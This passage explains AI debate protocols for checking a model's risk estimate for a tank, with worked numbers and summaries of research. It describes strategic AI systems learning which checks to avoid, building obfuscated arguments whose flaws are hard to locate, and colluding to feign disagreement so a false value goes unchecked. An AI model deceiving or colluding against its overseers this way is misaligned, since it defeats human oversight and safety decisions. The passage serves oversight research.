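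A plant or developer can test whether retraining worked by keeping one kind of check out of the training. Suppose the training uses only checks of written records, and engineers separately test some of the equipment. If false values fall from 10 percent to 2 percent in the record checks but stay at 10 percent in the equipment tests, the model has probably learned which checks to avoid.

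## Using a second AI system to find the component worth checking

A ranking or a random draw picks a component without anyone reading the evidence for it. A second AI system could read the evidence for every component, find the one that looks most doubtful and explain why, so people would only have to judge that one. Researchers have studied this idea under the name "debate" since 2018, mainly as a way to train AI systems on questions too hard for people to judge directly.

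### From a claim to one disputed point

In recursive debate, one system defends a claim by dividing it into subclaims, and a challenger picks the subclaim to dispute. Suppose the estimator reports the tank's backup cooling (B) as 0.02 when the true figure is 0.06:

1. The estimator claims that the total risk is below 0.005. Its subclaims are the five stated probabilities and the assumption that the events are independent.
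2. The challenger disputes the 0.02.
3. The estimator divides that figure into three further claims: the plant made 100 test starts, two of them failed, and the tests resemble real emergencies.
4. The challenger disputes the two failures and says that the log shows six.
5. An engineer reads the log and decides who is right. In training, the winner gets the reward.

The engineer doesn't have to look at the other four components. If each claim had ten subclaims and the debate went three levels deep, the full argument would end in 1,000 small claims, but a person would still judge only one. The challenger could also have disputed the independence assumption, which would never appear in an importance ranking.

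In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) calculate how little the judge has to read. One side writes down the result of every step in a calculation, and the other side, the challenger, points to a wrong step. The judge reads that step's position, result and two inputs. For a calculation with s yes-or-no steps, this is at most log₂ s + 3 bits, or about 23 bits for a million steps. The proof assumes that both sides have unlimited computing power, so the challenger can always find the wrong step.

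### When nobody can find the flaw

Real challengers have limits, and a dishonest system can exploit them. Barnes and Christiano (2020), in *Debate update*, call this problem obfuscated arguments. Their simplest example uses RSA-2048, a very large number that a quick test shows isn't prime but whose factors nobody knows. A dishonest debater picks a number X and argues that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X and none above it. Both debaters know that at least one of these claims is false, but if the honest debater could always tell which, they could factor the number. Splitting the claims into smaller ones doesn't help, and almost every small claim a judge examines turns out to be correct.

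Barnes and Christiano had people debate physics questions and found that, for every question they were studying, a dishonest debater could build an argument whose errors are hard to locate. The debater asserts many relevant subclaims, each with about an even chance of being true if the answer is wrong. Several are probably false, but even the debater doesn't know which.

The tank's estimator could do the same by deriving the 0.02 from 200 possible causes of failure, each with a stated probability of 0.0001. If one of those probabilities should be 0.0401, the true total for B is 0.06. The challenger might have evidence that similar systems fail 6 percent of the time, but none about which probability is wrong. If it picks one at random for the engineer to check, that figure will be correct 199 times out of 200.

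Here the engineer could ignore the 200 causes and compare B with the record of similar systems. That works only if people can check the challenger's reason for doubt, and they may not be able to check an intuition formed from many examples. Barnes and Christiano conclude that people may only be able to trust an argument if it is small enough, or would need enough flaws to fail, that a random search would find one. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2024) offers a method that avoids this problem, but the debaters have to write out the whole argument instead of only the disputed part.

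### Prover-estimator debate

A protocol from 2025 keeps the division into subclaims but no longer requires the second system to locate the flaw. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) gives the corrected version. Its "prover", also called Alice, is the system that defends the risk estimate, and its "estimator", also called Bob, is the second system. Alice and Bob are the less confusing names here, because the "estimator" is not the system defending the risk estimate.

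1. Alice says whether the main claim is true, and Bob gives a probability that it is.
2. Alice says whether Bob's probability for the current claim is too high, too low or about right, and divides the claim into subclaims.
3. Bob gives probabilities for the subclaims, including how likely they are to be true or false together.
4. Alice picks a subclaim, which becomes the current claim, and they return to step 2.
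5. When the claim is simple enough, a person judges it.

In each round Alice's payoff is

weight × a × (result − p),

where p is Bob's probability for the current claim and a is 1 if Alice called it too low, −1 if too high and 0 if about right. Bob loses whatever Alice gains. In the last round the result is the person's verdict, 1 for true and 0 for false. In earlier rounds a computer draws the truth of each subclaim using Bob's new probabilities and works out whether the current claim would follow, so Alice gains if Bob has contradicted himself in the direction she named. The weight grows each round, so a mistake that Alice exposes late outweighs anything she lost before. She also gets a small initial reward that is more likely the more Bob agrees with her answer.

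Bob can say that exactly one of the 200 causes is wrong and give each a 0.995 chance of being right. He can then reject the total without finding the error. If Alice picks a cause and says 0.995 is too low, she gains 0.005 in 199 cases out of 200 and loses 0.995 in the other, so her average gain is zero. It is also zero if she says 0.995 is too high.

### The tank with a false value for B

Suppose Alice reports B as 0.0005 instead of 0.06, which makes the stated total 0.00105. She claims that the total is below 0.005 and gives five subclaims, each that a component's true probability is at most twice the stated one. If all five hold, the total can't exceed 0.0032. She divides the claim only once, and an engineer then judges whichever subclaim she picks.

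If Bob believes the report and gives every subclaim a probability of 0.95, Alice earns the most in the last round by picking B and saying that 0.95 is too high. The engineer finds that B is false, and Alice gains 0.95. Picking any of the four true subclaims would earn her only 0.05. Alice's reward depends on Bob's mistakes, so she gains by exposing her own lie, and Bob learns to be more suspicious.

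If Bob had given B's subclaim a probability of 0.10, picking it would still earn the most. Another subclaim earns more only when Bob's probability for B falls below 0.05. His probability for the whole claim is then at most about 4 percent, assuming the subclaims are independent.

If people had used a formula to choose a single component to check, they would have chosen a different one. Overfilling, the shut-off and the vessel, which all have correct values, tie for the highest Fussell-Vesely importance, and the vessel has the highest Birnbaum importance.

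This result depends on Alice maximizing her payoff. A strategic estimator whose only goal was to keep the tank running could pick overfilling, gain 0.05 instead of 0.95, and let the engineer confirm a correct value. The protocol is meant to keep dishonesty from increasing the payoff during training, so a plant using it to inspect a single estimate should also look at Bob's probabilities.

### What the theorem guarantees

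The guarantee depends on how sensitive the argument is to mistakes. An argument is ρ-stable if its conclusion has at most a ρ × ε chance of being wrong whenever each subclaim's answer has at most an ε chance of being wrong. The tank's five subclaims must all be true, so ρ is 5. If a claim depends on what a majority of studies find, and two-thirds of the studies support it, a quarter of the supporting studies would have to be wrong to reverse the result, so ρ is 4 however many studies there are. The July 2026 version of the paper corrects an error in the earlier definition of stability that had invalidated the main theorem.

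The theorem has two parts. If Alice can answer every subclaim correctly and her argument is stable, she can earn an average of at least 1/ρ^(d+1) by being honest, where d is the number of levels, whatever Bob does. If she answers only a share s of the main questions correctly, there is a Bob who can keep her average payoff to

s/ρ^(d+1) + η,

where η is a small margin. With ρ = 5 and one level, an honest Alice earns at least 0.04, while one who is right 80 percent of the time earns at most 0.032 + η. Honesty therefore pays better if η is small enough. This is an average over many questions, not a promise that the judge will reach the right verdict on each.

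Bob's computing cost is at most proportional to

q × 2^(3q) × n × d² / η²,

where q is the number of subclaims at each step and n is the length of the question. The factor q × 2^(3q) is 128 for two subclaims, about 164,000 for five and 11 billion for ten. A large estimate therefore has to be divided a few parts at a time. But if a hundred components must all be right, dividing them in two at each step takes seven levels, and the number of debates needed for a useful training signal grows as 2⁷ = 128. Random checks of the components would find a single error about as fast.

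The proof constructs Bob using a procedure that needs the right answers. It therefore shows that an efficient Bob exists, but doesn't guarantee that training will find him.

The protocol can also reject a sound argument. Suppose a hundred subclaims are all true and all necessary. Bob can claim that exactly one is false, without knowing which, and give each a probability of 0.99. His claim implies that the main claim is false, but an honest Alice can gain only 0.01 in the last round because each of his probabilities is nearly right. The protocol treats this case the same way as the 200 causes, where Bob's doubt was justified. Rejecting a sound argument is safer than accepting a flawed one, though for the tank it could mean an unnecessary shutdown.

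Barnes made a similar objection in a comment on Brown-Cohen and Irving's *Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), a plain summary of the original version. She praised the mathematics but said the protocol doesn't solve the examples in her 2020 post. The summary leaves open how often real questions have stable arguments.

### Letting the second system choose at random

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer protocol in which Bob again chooses the subclaim. He first calculates ρ and wins immediately if Alice's argument is too sensitive. Otherwise, he draws a subclaim at random, with probabilities that give him at least a 1/ρ chance of picking a false one if the current claim is false. With ρ = 4 and three levels, one debate has at least a 1 in 64 chance of catching a false claim, so about 190 debates give a 95 percent chance of catching it.

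To find the probabilities, Bob gives each subclaim a weight. Every combination of errors that would reverse the conclusion must have a total weight of at least 1, and the sum of all the weights must be as small as possible. This also works for the original tank estimate if outside evidence limits how wrong each component can be. Suppose again that A, B, C and D could be three times their stated values and E five times. An error in A or B alone would push the total above 0.005, as would errors in any two of C, D and E. The best weights are 1 for A and B and 0.5 for the others, which sum to 3.5. Dividing each weight by this sum gives the probability that Bob uses his one check on that component, which is 0.29 each for A and B and 0.14 each for C, D and E. Any lie or combination of lies that changes the decision then has at least a 29 percent chance of being caught.

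Li and colleagues' guarantee holds for each question, not just on average. They also prove that a protocol that can only ask people for judgements needs a number of judgements that grows in proportion to ρᵈ in the worst case. To do much better on a particular estimate, a second system would need information about where the error is likely to be.

### What experiments have found

Only one of these studies tried to train systems with prover-estimator debate, and it didn't work. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) used Llama models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, small by current standards, and questions about long passages of text. Larger language models replaced the human judge. After up to 100 rounds of training, the smallest model's accuracy as Bob was still around 0.6, and Alice's average reward stayed mostly negative. Alice's subclaims often had little to do with the claim they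 were meant to support. Guan and Hou don't regard this as a refutation, and they didn't test obfuscated arguments, but the result shows that incentives that are good in theory may not be enough for a model to learn from.

Simpler debates, in which people read both sides and choose an answer, have had better results. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) describes experiments with 507 people on unfamiliar scientific and technological developments. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for opposite statements over three turns each. Debate raised the share of single judges who chose the true statement from 41.3 to 57.6 percent, though more than four in ten were still wrong afterwards. When one AI adviser argued for an assigned answer, accuracy did not change significantly, going from 51.3 to 48.8 percent.

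Language models didn't benefit as reliably. Without any instructions about prior beliefs, GPT-5.2's accuracy as a judge rose from 84.9 to 90.4 percent, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3 to 78.9 percent, though the fall could be due to chance. But in an earlier study of COVID-19 claims, *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), language models imitating particular people reached 78.5 percent accuracy with debate, compared with 70.1 percent for the human judges.

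Comparing debate with a single adviser may make debate look better than it is, because the adviser has to defend the wrong answer half the time. *Confirmation bias* (2025) reports two studies in which people could instead question a capable model freely, and none of the more elaborate methods tested had an overall advantage. An engineer with an honest model might therefore do just as well by asking it questions. If the estimator is strategic, the adviser who defends a false answer is the more realistic comparison.

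Stronger models may also be harder to oversee. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites an earlier comparison of four oversight games. In that comparison, debate did best for a given gap in ability, but every method's success rate fell as the overseen system became stronger. Carro and colleagues cite a training experiment in which debate improved mathematical accuracy but the debaters learned to exploit the judge. These results concern whole answers, so they are only indirect evidence about how well a second system can pick out one component of a risk estimate.

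### Shared blind spots and collusion

In the discussion of the 2025 summary, Irving said that Bob needs to know what Alice knows, which is easiest to arrange if both are the same model or similar ones. But similar models tend to make the same mistakes. Most of the simulated experts made the same mistake about the ransom payment, and a second system built on the same model might have accepted their figure.

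A strategic estimator could also run its own copy of the second system to find out which false values that system would dispute. The choice of component would then be predictable again. If both systems had the goal of keeping the tank running, they could pretend to disagree about overfilling and never mention B. Training them with opposed rewards discourages this, but it doesn't guarantee that they will remain opponents after training.

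People can also be misled. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) points out that a debate can produce the right verdict and still steer the judge by how it presents true evidence. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, lists good human input among the conditions debate needs, along with a solution to obfuscated arguments and assurance that training explores enough strategies.

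A plant can protect itself by keeping some random checks that neither system controls. Suppose it can make two checks, and the second system's choice exposes a harmful lie 80 percent of the time. The plant could use both checks on the second system's choices, or use one of them for a random draw with the probabilities from the weighted rule:

| Why the second system misses lies | Two choices by the second system | One choice and one random draw |
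|---|---|---|
| Unrelated mistakes | 96% | 86% |
| A blind spot that affects both choices | 80% | 86% |
| Collusion, so it never exposes a lie | 0% | 29% |

The figures are the chances of catching the lie, and those for the random draw are minimums. The random check lowers that chance by ten percentage points if the second system's mistakes are unrelated, but it is the only protection if the systems collude.

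Random checks also show how much to trust the second system. If engineers check 100 components chosen at random from those it didn't dispute across many estimates, and find no errors, then probably fewer than 3 percent of such components have false values.
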